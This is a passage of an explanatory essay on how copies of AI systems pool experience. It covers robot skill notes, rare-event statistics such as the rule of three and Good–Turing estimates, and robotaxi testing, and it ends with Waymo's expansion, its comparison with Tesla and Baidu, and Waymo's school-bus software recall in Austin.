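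Written notes need even fewer resources, and people can read and correct them. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a robot system whose weights never change. An AI agent watches a few demonstrations and writes down each step as a block that states its goal, when it applies and how to check that it worked. The system works out the grasp and path afresh in each scene. It succeeded in 99.9% of trials on a standard set of simulated tasks and 92.4% when the researchers varied the conditions. Nie and colleagues argue that a repair made in shared weights also affects behaviour that was fine before, whereas a faulty block can be inspected and replaced separately.

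Software agents already exchange skill files, which are folders of instructions and sometimes code. In *SkillsBench* (2026), carefully prepared files raised the average success rate across 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5%, though the gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points depending on the model and the software around it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* that files models wrote for themselves brought no measurable benefit on the same benchmark. They examined 138,133 public skill files and found at least one defect in 91.8% of them. Some defects were trivial, such as a repeated heading, but 52.3% of the files failed to explain when an agent should use them. Other files contained file locations from the author's own computer or commands that run on only one operating system, so they depended on the setup where they had first worked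 in ways their authors had not noticed.

A good skill file can also be wrong for the setting where it is used. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites tests on software projects in which skill files helped only a little and sometimes made results worse by conflicting with the project's own context. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that the agent also has to recognise that a file applies and choose it over plausible alternatives, a difficulty SKILL also had with its modules. Notes also leave out tacit knowledge, which has to be passed on through weights or recordings.

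### What every copy can know

Bostrom describes a billion copies that each know whatever any of them learned in the past hour. This is plausible if "knowing" means having access to the lesson. Notes and modules are small enough to send to every copy, and a module works as well in the thousandth robot as in the first. Joint training can combine the lessons that hold in every kitchen into one set of weights, much as Hinton describes.

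When a copy shares a lesson that holds only in some kitchens, it must also share a record of where the lesson applies, and the copy that receives it must recognise when it is in such a kitchen. A robot in a kitchen that no copy has seen receives lessons from a thousand other kitchens, but it still has to find out which of them hold there.

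## How much experience does it take to learn rare events?

A robot in a new kitchen soon learns which drawer sticks, because it opens the drawer every day, but it may work there for years before a pan catches fire. The robot needs to cope with events it has met once or never. People also need evidence that it seldom does serious harm, and showing that something is rare takes a lot of experience. Copies help with both problems, since a thousand instances gather experience a thousand times as fast as one, but how much they help depends on what their sites have in common.

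### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot has loaded n dishes without breaking any. If it breaks each dish with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Values of p that make this chance smaller than 5% are hard to believe. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

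p ≈ 3/n.

According to what statisticians call the rule of three, after n trials with no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule when reading reports of operations with no complications. For example, a hundred operations without a death are compatible with a risk of death as high as 3%.

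It takes 630 dishes without a breakage, or three weeks in one kitchen, to rule out a failure rate of one dish in 210, which is the rate of the robot that breaks a dish a week. A thousand robots in a thousand kitchens could finish the test with an average of less than one dish each. That would be good evidence about the average kitchen, but more than a third of the kitchens would have contributed no data.

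*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the American research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance that autonomous cars would have to cover without a death to show that they were no deadlier. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a fleet of 4,500 would need about 102 days. The fleet's combined record is more informative if the cars run identical software, because they are then close to being one driver. A clean record from 4,500 human drivers would leave open that a few of them were dangerous.

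Even a safe fleet may have a fatal crash during testing. Cars as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and cars twice as safe would have a 22% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the mileage needed for tests that allow some deaths. The last column of the table extends their figures to the larger fleet.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Miles | 100 cars | 4,500 cars |
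|---|---|---|---|
| At most 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, if none occur | 3.9 million | 2 months | 1.4 days |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, if none occur | 275 million | 12.5 years | 102 days |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 8.9 years |
| A death rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 500 years | 11.5 years |

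These calculations assume that the driver and the conditions stay the same. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, warned a mailing list for safety specialists that every software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience (Koopman, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). If a company updated its software weekly and discarded all earlier miles, 4,500 cars would have about 19 million miles on each version. A week without a death would then show only that the death rate was below 16 per 100 million miles, about fifteen times the human rate. Most updates leave most of the driving unchanged, so earlier miles should still count for something, but not all of them in full.

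Differences between places weaken the evidence in the same way. In drug safety, specialists also apply the rule of three to subgroups of patients, such as one age group, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The miles a fleet drives in one city are also a subgroup. If 275 million miles without a death are spread evenly over a hundred cities, each city has 2.75 million, and its own record shows only that the rate there is below 109 deaths per 100 million miles. To draw a stronger conclusion about that city, one has to argue that the other ninety-nine resemble it.

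### How much remains unseen

A record of past mishaps can also be used to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. The statistician I. J. Good published the method, known as the Good–Turing estimate, in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's from their wartime work on German codes. It divides the number of mishaps that are the only recorded examples of their kind by the total number recorded. If robots have logged 10,000 mishaps, and 300 of those are the only examples of their kind, the next mishap has about a 3% chance of being a kind that no robot has met.

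The reason is easiest to see by removing one mishap from the log and asking whether the others include an example of the same kind. They don't if that mishap was the only one of its kind, so the share of such mishaps measures how often the log would have left a robot unprepared. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, give the algebra. If kind k makes up a share p_k of all mishaps, it is absent from n − 1 observations with probability (1 − p_k)^(n−1). The expected share of future mishaps that are new is therefore

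Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^(n−1),

and this is also the expected share of one-off kinds among n observations.

Mossel and Ohannessian also prove that no method can estimate the unseen share with small percentage error for every possible pattern of frequencies. The Good–Turing estimate succeeds for power laws, in which frequencies fall off slowly enough to leave a heavy tail of rare kinds, but it can fail when frequencies fall off much faster.

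How quickly new experience reduces the unseen share depends on the same pattern. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) works this out for a deliberately simple learner, which memorises the right response to each kind of event it has met and knows nothing about the rest. The kinds are numbered from most common to rarest, and kind k is assumed to have frequency p_k = c k^−a, where a is greater than 1 and c makes the frequencies add up to one. If a = 2, the tenth kind is a hundredth as common as the first.

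After n observations, the learner has probably met the kinds with frequencies well above 1/n and missed most of those well below it. The boundary lies at the kind K for which c K^−a = 1/n, so K = (cn)^(1/a). Everything rarer than K adds up to roughly c K^(1−a)/(a − 1). Substituting the value of K gives

unseen share ∝ n^−(1 − 1/a).

For a = 2, the unseen share falls as one over the square root of n, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times the data. For a = 1.5, it falls as one over the cube root, and the same reduction takes 1,000 times the data.

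| Observations | Unseen share if a = 2 | Unseen share if a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 4.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.94% |

A thousand robots that share everything gather as much experience in one year as a single robot would in a thousand years. That divides the unseen share by about 32 if a = 2, and by 10 if a = 1.5. This is a very large advantage over any human apprentice, but the next thousandfold increase in experience would take a million robots working for a year, or the same thousand robots working for a thousand years.

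Some collections of rare events behave differently. Hutter shows that if there are only m kinds of event, all equally common, the unseen share falls roughly as e^(−n/m) after n observations, so a fleet that has made ten times m observations has seen practically all of them.

### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, used two imaginary cases to show why this matters for safety. In both, a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the company tests its cars for a billion miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The test cars meet each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all.

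Now suppose there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The cars still meet about 1,000 surprises, but these cover only 1% of the kinds. After the engineers fix every problem they found, the distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

The overall rate of surprises is the same whether there are 100 kinds or 100,000, so the company could not use it to tell which situation it was in. It could use the Good–Turing estimate, which depends on how many surprises in the log are the only one of their kind. With 100 kinds, almost none of the 1,000 surprises would be, while with 100,000 kinds about 990 would be. A company could check this in its own incident records, although its engineers would have to agree on when two incidents count as the same kind.

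Ordinary things can combine into an enormous number of different situations. For example, 100 features can form 161,700 combinations of three. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (Koopman, 2026) compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop for the pedestrian, wait for them to cross and then drive on, but it should stay stopped for the worker until the sign changes to "slow". A training set could contain thousands of people, poles and stop signs without containing either scene.

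### Shared and local tails

Pooling data speeds up learning only about events that sites have in common. Suppose an event happens once in ten years at each site and is much the same everywhere, like a pan fire. Across a thousand pooled sites, it happens about every 3.65 days. If an equally rare event is peculiar to one site, the wait is still ten years on average, because it never happens at the other 999. Many events are shared by some sites but not all. If an event happens once in T years at each of m sites, it happens somewhere in the pool every T/m years. For example, if twenty of the thousand sites have the same model of dishwasher, a fault that each machine develops once in ten years would turn up about every six months.

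The long tail therefore has a shared part, which pooling shortens, and a local part, which pooling does not affect. The value of pooling depends on the size of the local part as well as the number of robots. Suppose that a = 2 for both parts, and that half the unfamiliar events a lone robot faces are local. Pooling a thousand sites divides the shared half by 32, so the robot still faces 52% as many unfamiliar events as before. Pooling a million sites would reduce that only to slightly over 50%. If a tenth of the events are local, pooling a thousand sites reduces the total to 13%.

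Koopman's examples from Pittsburgh illustrate the local part. They include chairs that residents put in the street to reserve parking spaces, families walking to worship on Friday evenings, students running across a busy road from their buses just before class, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green. Most of these are local but not very rare. A car that works in the right neighbourhood will encounter the families every Friday, and a resident could explain the parking chairs in a sentence. A model trained on enough text may have learned about them before it drives there.

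Sending more cars to Pittsburgh would also help with habits like these, because a thousand cars encounter more of the city's driving than one, but it would not help with an underpass that floods once in ten years, because more cars would not make the floods more frequent. The hardest local events to learn are those that are rare at the site and missing from any record an AI could read.

### A faint signal in ordinary data

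A network can encounter a rare event and still fail to learn from it. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that dangerous moments are so scarce in driving data that ordinary ones obscure what a network could learn from them. In the task they consider, only a fraction ρ of the examples carry useful information about safety. The other examples contribute nothing on average to the slope of the error that training follows, but each one still shifts the weights slightly, which adds noise.

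The paper compares the usual average with one in which the ordinary examples count as zero. Both give the right answer on average, but the variance (random error) of the usual one is at least 1/ρ times as large, where ρ is the fraction of examples that are dangerous. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so ordinary training needs at least 1/ρ times as many to reach the same precision. If one example in a million is dangerous, it needs at least a million times as many.

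That figure depends on the assumption that slopes are about as large in ordinary examples as in dangerous ones. Liu and Feng expect this to be roughly true early in training, when the weights are still close to random. Once a network drives well in ordinary traffic, ordinary examples may produce much smaller slopes and less noise. But a safer car also has fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

Liu and Feng think that rarity itself is the problem and that the shape of the tail is not essential, while Koopman thinks the number of different kinds of rare event matters a great deal. Their arguments apply to different stages of learning. A child running out from behind a parked van is a well-known danger, but it may appear too rarely in the data for a network to learn the right response. In Koopman's second case, even a network that learned perfectly from a single example would be unprepared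 for 99% of the surprises.

### Learning more from less

The most direct answer to Liu and Feng's problem is to select the data. Developers can search a fleet's recordings for dangerous moments and train mainly on those, which removes much of the noise. Recognising the useful moments is difficult, however. Liu and Feng (2022), an earlier version of the paper, explains that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs near misses in which the car did the right thing. Tesla has proposed finding such moments by comparing what its software would have done with what the human driver did. Copying makes this search more productive, because one instance's near miss can be used to train all of them, but the search cannot find events that have not happened yet.

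Training on selected data doesn't always work either. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried and failed to help the robotaxi company Waymo teach its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, where one network handles everything from camera images to driving decisions. Such systems learn sophisticated behaviour with less engineering, but engineers may struggle to work out which data would correct a bad habit.

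Simulation can produce dangerous events on demand. The University of Michigan (2023) reported that Liu's team had trained virtual vehicles on real traffic data that included rare dangerous events, then used them to challenge a self-driving car on a test track. This sped up testing by thousands of times. Even a thousandfold gain would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 275,000, as long as the virtual drivers drive dangerously in the same ways and proportions as real ones. Liu and Feng warn that errors in a simulation can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is.

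A computer can simulate 161,700 combinations of ordinary elements without anyone having imagined each one. Koopman's objection that simulation tests only what its designers have thought of is therefore too strong for unexpected combinations. It does hold for elements the simulator lacks, since a simulator with no parking chairs will never place one in a parking space.

Generalisation could save far more data, because the number of kinds of surprise depends partly on the learner. Suppose Koopman's 100,000 kinds belong to 100 families of 1,000, and one example from a family teaches a car to handle the rest. The test cars would meet each family about ten times in a billion miles, so they could learn to handle surprises that are individually too rare to learn from. Liu and Feng note that people learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training, and they hope that large models trained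 on text and images will bring similar general knowledge to driving. Without such knowledge, a small change can make a system fail. Koopman's team found that an early vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones.

Recent evidence on how far generalisation reduces the need for data is mixed. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) trained networks on artificial data in which simple features combined into more complex ones, and the frequencies of the simple features followed a power law. For classification, the error eventually fell at the same rate that Hutter had calculated for pure memorisation, after a long initial phase that depended on how the features combined. For next-symbol prediction, which is how language models train,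 the power law did not affect the eventual rate. The amount of data needed to learn a long tail of rare events may therefore depend on the training task as well as on the environment, although artificial data cannot show how much less data a network would need on a real street.

Tests on real robots usually have too few trials to answer the question for rare events. Even if the kitchen robot that worked without local retraining had succeeded in all 296 trials, the rule of three would only have put its failure rate below about 1%, and pan fires are much rarer than that.

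### Knowing when to stop

A robot that notices a situation is unfamiliar can sometimes avoid harm without understanding what is happening, by putting down the plate, slowing the car or asking a person for help. If it recognises nine out of ten unfamiliar events and responds safely to those, the dangerous part of the unseen share falls tenfold. Getting the same reduction from more data would take 100 times as much if a = 2, or 1,000 times as much if a = 1.5. Such caution also works for local events, which pooling experience does not cover.

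Koopman argues in the same 2026 essay that robotaxi companies already depend on this approach. After spending tens of billions of dollars, they have found that there are too many unusual situations to capture in training, so their cars call remote assistants when unsure. He expects that covering enough of the tail through training will take at least a decade, if it is possible at all. This forecast is his judgement, based partly on recent incidents, and nobody has measured the tail well enough to confirm it. It could prove much too pessimistic if driving systems get better at generalising.

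For remote help to work, the car must recognise that it needs help, which is difficult because machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant must then understand the scene, which could take tens of seconds or longer, and still have enough time and control to do something useful. Assistants also make mistakes that the car cannot detect, such as misjudging the colour of a traffic light.

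Identical copies make it harder to decide how many assistants to employ. A power cut that puts out a city's traffic lights can affect every car there at once, and cars running the same software may all need help within the same few minutes. If cars needed help independently, a small staff could serve a large fleet, because only a few cars would need help at any moment.

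## Why did robotaxis take more than a decade when every car shares its lessons?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has roughly 4,000 robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). For years, it has used the whole fleet's experience on public streets to improve the software the cars share. But Google began the project in 2009, and the general public could not hail a driverless car until October 2020, which seems a long time if one car's lesson can reach all the others.

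### From a few Priuses to fifteen cities

Google's engineers first set out to drive ten uninterrupted 100-mile routes. Within months they had driven more autonomous miles than anyone before them, according to Waymo's *Our mission is to be the world’s most trusted driver*. But a car that could complete a chosen route was still far from being a taxi. In 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, took the first fully driverless ride on public roads, in a small car with a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Two years later, Waymo invited residents of Phoenix to try its cars with an employee at the wheel.

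A few hundred of these early riders began travelling without the employee in the summer of 2019, according to TTNews' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*. But only 5 to 10% of Waymo's rides in 2020 were driverless until the company opened the driverless service to the public on October 8. In its announcement, Waymo (2020) gave this figure and promised that all rides would soon be driverless.

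The next cities came slowly. Waymo opened San Francisco and Los Angeles to everyone in 2024, and added Austin and Atlanta in 2025. It added Miami in early 2026, then started service in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on a single day in February. That brought the total to ten cities, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026). Nashville followed in April. Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 on September 1, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), and Las Vegas opened two weeks later. In late October the company began adding nearly 250 square miles to its service in five cities.

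Ridership grew even faster than the list of cities. Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* reported more than 400,000 a week by early 2026. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) compiles state data showing about 357,000 a week in California alone that September, although nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger.

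The service is less evenly spread than one might assume from the number of cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each city. San Francisco had more than 1,200 cars, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500, while Denver and San Antonio had only dozens each.

### How safely the copies drive

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in its five longest-served areas up to June 2026. Over that distance, they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than Waymo estimates human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death (about 3, compared with 58).

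Waymo makes this comparison itself, but it uses crash reports required by federal rules and publishes enough detail for others to repeat the work. The human figures exclude freeways and are adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For injuries, they also include an estimate of crashes not reported to the police. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars are also limited to roads mapped in advance. These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but they seem too small to account for an 82% gap.

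The figures for separate cities are more directly relevant to copying. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rate varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, though differences in reporting may explain some of that variation. So the shared software, after local preparation, performs about equally well in five rather different cities.

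There is much less local evidence about the most serious crashes. Waymo had none in Atlanta, but its cars have driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than them would have a 15% chance of having none. The newest cities have even less local evidence. Fifty cars that each drove 1,000 miles a week would need more than three years to match Atlanta's total.

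### How one car's lesson reaches the rest

In 2023, Waymo wrote that its software updates improve the entire fleet, "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet". The lesson first goes through the company's engineers and data centres, and the cars receive it in the next software release.

Earlier that year, for example, very heavy fog in San Francisco's Balboa Terrace neighbourhood had caused a problem for Waymo's service. In a case like this, engineers start with the car's log, which records what the sensors detected and what the software did. They search the logs for informative moments, such as a sudden stop or a call for remote help. They add the useful ones to the training data, mark what the software should have recognised or done, and retrain the networks.

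Engineers then reconstruct the scene in simulation and run the new software through it. They can thicken the fog or move a cyclist into the car's path, and they rerun older scenes to check that the update hasn't made anything worse. After further tests on real roads, they release the software to every car. In the Balboa Terrace case, Waymo tested newer software on the same scenario and found that it would have driven through the fog.

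This method pools the data and trains shared networks, so it avoids the problems of averaging copies trained separately. But only the final step, copying, is instant. How long the earlier steps take depends on how often an event happens and how easily engineers can tell what the car should have done.

Emergency vehicles are a favourable case for shared learning, because Waymo's cars met an active one about once every 100 miles in 2023, or hundreds a day across the fleet. Even so, some of what the cars needed to learn was hard to find in driving logs. For example, Waymo learned that police officers and firefighters are more reassured when a car facing a blocked street starts to turn around by reversing rather than by moving forward. Other common situations, including stopped school buses, have proved harder to handle.

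For most of the decade, the cars also had little experience to share, though they could have shared it on a large scale. Google had only seven test cars in 2010. By Waymo's own figures, its cars drove only about 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel between the start of 2019 and September 2020. By the time Waymo published its 170-million-mile safety update, the fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, or 65,000 miles in less than three hours.

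### What each new city still requires

Waymo arrived in Denver in September 2025, a year before it carried its first public riders. Metzger's *We tried Denver's new Waymo self-driving taxis* describes how employees first drove the cars themselves to map the city, then moved to the passenger seat while the software drove, and finally sent the cars out empty. The map records fixed features such as lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, so the software can focus on what moves. Once one group of cars has made the map, every other car in the city can use a copy.

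The supervised driving shows where the shared software falls short. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready*, a post from November 2025, describes how engineers compare the software's performance in the new city with a baseline from places where it is already proven. They look for local features that cause trouble, refine the software where necessary, and test it again in simulation and on the road. The refinements go into the regular releases, so a lesson from Denver can help in the next city with similar streets. Staff also train local police and firefighters to deal with the cars.

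According to the same post, these local differences are "becoming fewer with every city". That is plausible, because each new city shares some surprises with the cities a fleet has already learned. But the post doesn't count the differences, so the best available check is how long Waymo takes to open a city. The table measures this from the first trips with nobody at the wheel, which usually carried only employees, to the day anyone could book a ride. The dates come from the company's announcements and history.

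| City | First driverless trips | Open to anyone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Late 2017 | Late 2020 | About 3 years |
| San Francisco | Early 2022 | 2024 | About 2 years |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 2024 | 1 to 2 years |
| Dallas and Houston | Late 2025 | August 2026 | About 9 months |
| San Antonio | Late 2025 | October 2026 | About 11 months |
| San Diego and Tampa | July 2026 | October 2026 | About 3 months |

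Waymo now needs much less time to prepare a new city. Denver took a year, compared with more than three years for Phoenix. Waymo announced on July 8 that driverless trips would soon begin in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas, and Denver had its first public riders less than eight weeks later.

However, the table can't show that fewer local differences caused the change. Waymo had far more money and staff in 2026 than in 2020, and a city's waiting list may last longer because there are too few cars. Waymo also chooses which cities to enter and where in each city to start. Its first service area in Las Vegas covered only about 24 square miles (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*). When it announced its return to Las Vegas, Waymo (2025) called the city's driving "familiar" and mentioned regular visits over the years, so some preparation there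 began long before the launch.

Cities that are harder to drive in may also reverse the trend. Public service in Denver opened in September, so it has not yet run through a full winter. Waymo recently announced on its blog that it does not expect to carry its first riders in Toronto until 2028, though Canadian rules may explain that date as much as snow does.

### Companies with more data, or less

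If a lack of experience was holding robotaxis back, Tesla should have had a large advantage. It sells cars with driver-assistance software that steers and brakes while the owner supervises, and by late 2025 it had reported more than six billion miles driven that way. Waymo's safety record at the start of 2026 covered 127 million miles without a driver, so Tesla had nearly fifty times as many miles.

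Yet Waymo opened its driverless service more than four years before Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers, in Austin in June 2025, and Tesla's cars still had an employee in the front passenger seat. In February 2026, Waymo served ten metropolitan areas, while Tesla and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox were still testing in only a few places, according to the Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026).

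Six billion supervised miles provide less information than six billion driverless miles would. When an owner takes over before a mistake becomes a crash, the log records that something went wrong, but not whether the software would have recovered. Many of the miles also repeat the same commutes. Tesla also chose a harder version of the problem. Its cars rely on cameras without lidar, the laser sensors Waymo uses to measure distance, and its software is meant to work almost anywhere without a detailed map.

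Tesla's approach could still succeed later. Its service area in Houston had grown to about 250 square miles by October 2026, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Waymo's was about 50 square miles in Herger's list from September. The size of a service area doesn't show how many cars operate there or how safely they drive, but a system that needs less local mapping could plausibly spread faster once it is reliable enough.

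The Chinese company Baidu, working with its own data and under different regulators from Waymo's, took about nine years to get from its first research to paid driverless rides. It began work on self-driving cars in 2013 and received permission in August 2022 to charge for rides with nobody in the driver's seat in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. By October 2025, it was reporting up to 250,000 driverless rides a week, the level Waymo had reached that April.

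Baidu started four years after Google but opened a comparable service only about two years after Google did. If the main obstacle had been the time needed to accumulate experience, the later start should have delayed Baidu more. The dates fit better with improvements that reached both companies at once, such as better machine-learning methods or computer chips, although Baidu may also have learned from Google's publications and mistakes. Two companies are too few to settle the matter, but together with Tesla's record they make it unlikely that the volume of data was the main bottleneck.

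### What held the cars back

Regulation is the easiest explanation to test because permits have dates. Waymo was running driverless cars near Phoenix in 2017, but the public could not use them for another three years, and Arizona's rules cannot explain that wait. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* notes that California regulators approved Waymo's use of the state's freeways in March 2024. Waymo didn't offer public freeway rides until November 2025. Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025) reports that the company had spent more than a year testing on freeways with employees and their guests.

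Elsewhere, waiting for official approval does delay robotaxis. Waymo had planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026, but by late August it still lacked three official approvals it needed, according to Popa. *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reports that the last approval for San Diego arrived in August. Public service began there within weeks. But service in Denver and Tampa, which didn't need California's approval, began on the same day, so Waymo's own timetable probably affected the San Diego launch too.

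The price of sensors explains less of the delay. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that a single top-quality lidar had cost about $75,000 in 2009 and that the company had cut the price by more than 90%. Expensive sensors limit how many cars a company can afford, and therefore how much experience it can pool. But Google could easily have afforded lidars for several hundred test cars, and the price had fallen well before the public service began.

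Accidents changed the industry. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and Uber stopped testing for months. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors owned, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later gave up on robotaxis. These crashes may have made Waymo more careful, but the second did not stop its growth. Its weekly rides rose 25-fold between May 2023 and April 2025.

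The remaining explanations are the long tail of rare events, the work of verification and the limits of older machine learning, which are much harder to separate. The long tail cannot be the only cause, because the cars were still struggling with ordinary driving nine years into the project. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo to open its driverless ride-hailing service to the public in Arizona* (2020) cites reports from August 2018 that the cars had trouble turning corners and merging into heavy traffic. Cars do these things many times a day, so the engineers can't have been short of examples.

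Weaker learning methods are a more natural explanation for that kind of failure. When Google started, most computer vision still depended on features that engineers designed by hand, and most researchers in the field weren't convinced by deep neural networks until 2012. By 2023 Waymo was describing machine learning as the backbone of its driving software. But the company also gained better sensors, faster computers and more experience over those years. Training the old software on the new data could show how much the methods contributed, but Waymo hasn't published such an experiment.

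Verification took time. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) credits the Phoenix launch partly to more than a decade of work on safety practices. The company could not have waited for statistical proof, because 65,000 driverless miles are far too few to estimate the risk of a fatal crash. It also had to rely on supervised driving, simulation and engineering judgement. It is unclear how much of the delay to count as verification, since a year of test drives both uncovers faults and gathers evidence that few remain. Only the company's internal records could show how often testers found something that needed fixing.

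### One slow skill and many quick cities

People who doubt the power of copying can point to the eleven years before Waymo's driverless service in Phoenix. Waymo's cars could share everything they learned throughout that time, but the company still had to invent better software, find its faults and test the corrections. If the software merges badly, a thousand cars running it can collect many examples of the problem, but someone still has to work out how to fix it.

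People who expect copying to matter a great deal can point to Waymo's later expansion. It went from six metropolitan areas to fifteen between the beginning of February and the middle of September 2026, and it prepared several of them at the same time. A human taxi company doesn't have to train every driver from scratch, but it can't give all its drivers the same improvement in a single update.

Both readings fit the earlier formula for total practice, L + na, if L is the work of learning to drive at all and *a* is the extra work at each new site. For Waymo, L was very large, and *a* has been falling. Measured in calendar time, *a* is still larger for Waymo than for a person. Someone who has driven in Phoenix for years can move to Denver and drive there the same day, without a new map or months of supervision. Part of the difference is that officials and passengers accept a human driver's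 licence as enough evidence in a new city, while Waymo wants much stronger evidence before it sends out a car with no driver.

But the company has to do this local learning only once per city, instead of once per car. After it has prepared San Francisco, each additional car there needs little more than its own calibration, so more than 1,200 cars use the results of one round of local learning. Household robots could not share local learning in the same way, because most kitchens would have only one robot.

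## Do fleet-wide software fixes work everywhere they are sent?

An update sent to every Waymo can spread mistakes as easily as improvements. By mid-September 2025, the company had sent most of its fleet new software that led some cars to drive past stopped school buses. Drivers throughout the United States must wait for these buses while children get on and off. Waymo found a cause within weeks and corrected the software in every car, but the violations continued.

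### The first nineteen violations

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass while a bus is stopped with its red lights flashing and stop sign out, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On November 20, 2025, the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed buses 19 times since the school year began in August, or about 1.5 times a week. Their letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), describes one car that drove past a bus when a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

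Human drivers illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, so Waymo's cars were a very small part of the problem. But a fair comparison must account for how many stopped buses each group encountered. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, asked Waymo how many its cars had encountered in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

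NHTSA had begun investigating in October, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around the front of a stopped bus near children getting off. In the document that opened the investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that the fleet drove about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the road. Waymo says the older features had never caused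 this until then. The first case it knows of happened on September 22.

### An update, a recall and a parking lot

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. On October 30, a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The correction passed Waymo's tests, and the company installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17.

Waymo also told the district in a November 5 letter that updates were in place. Five of the 19 violations came after that letter, though some of those cars may still have been running the old software. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, places all 19 after the update, but 19 is the school-year total in the district's letter.

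The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, saying it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On December 10, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 cars. The recall formally reported an update that all of the cars already had, so none had to visit a garage.

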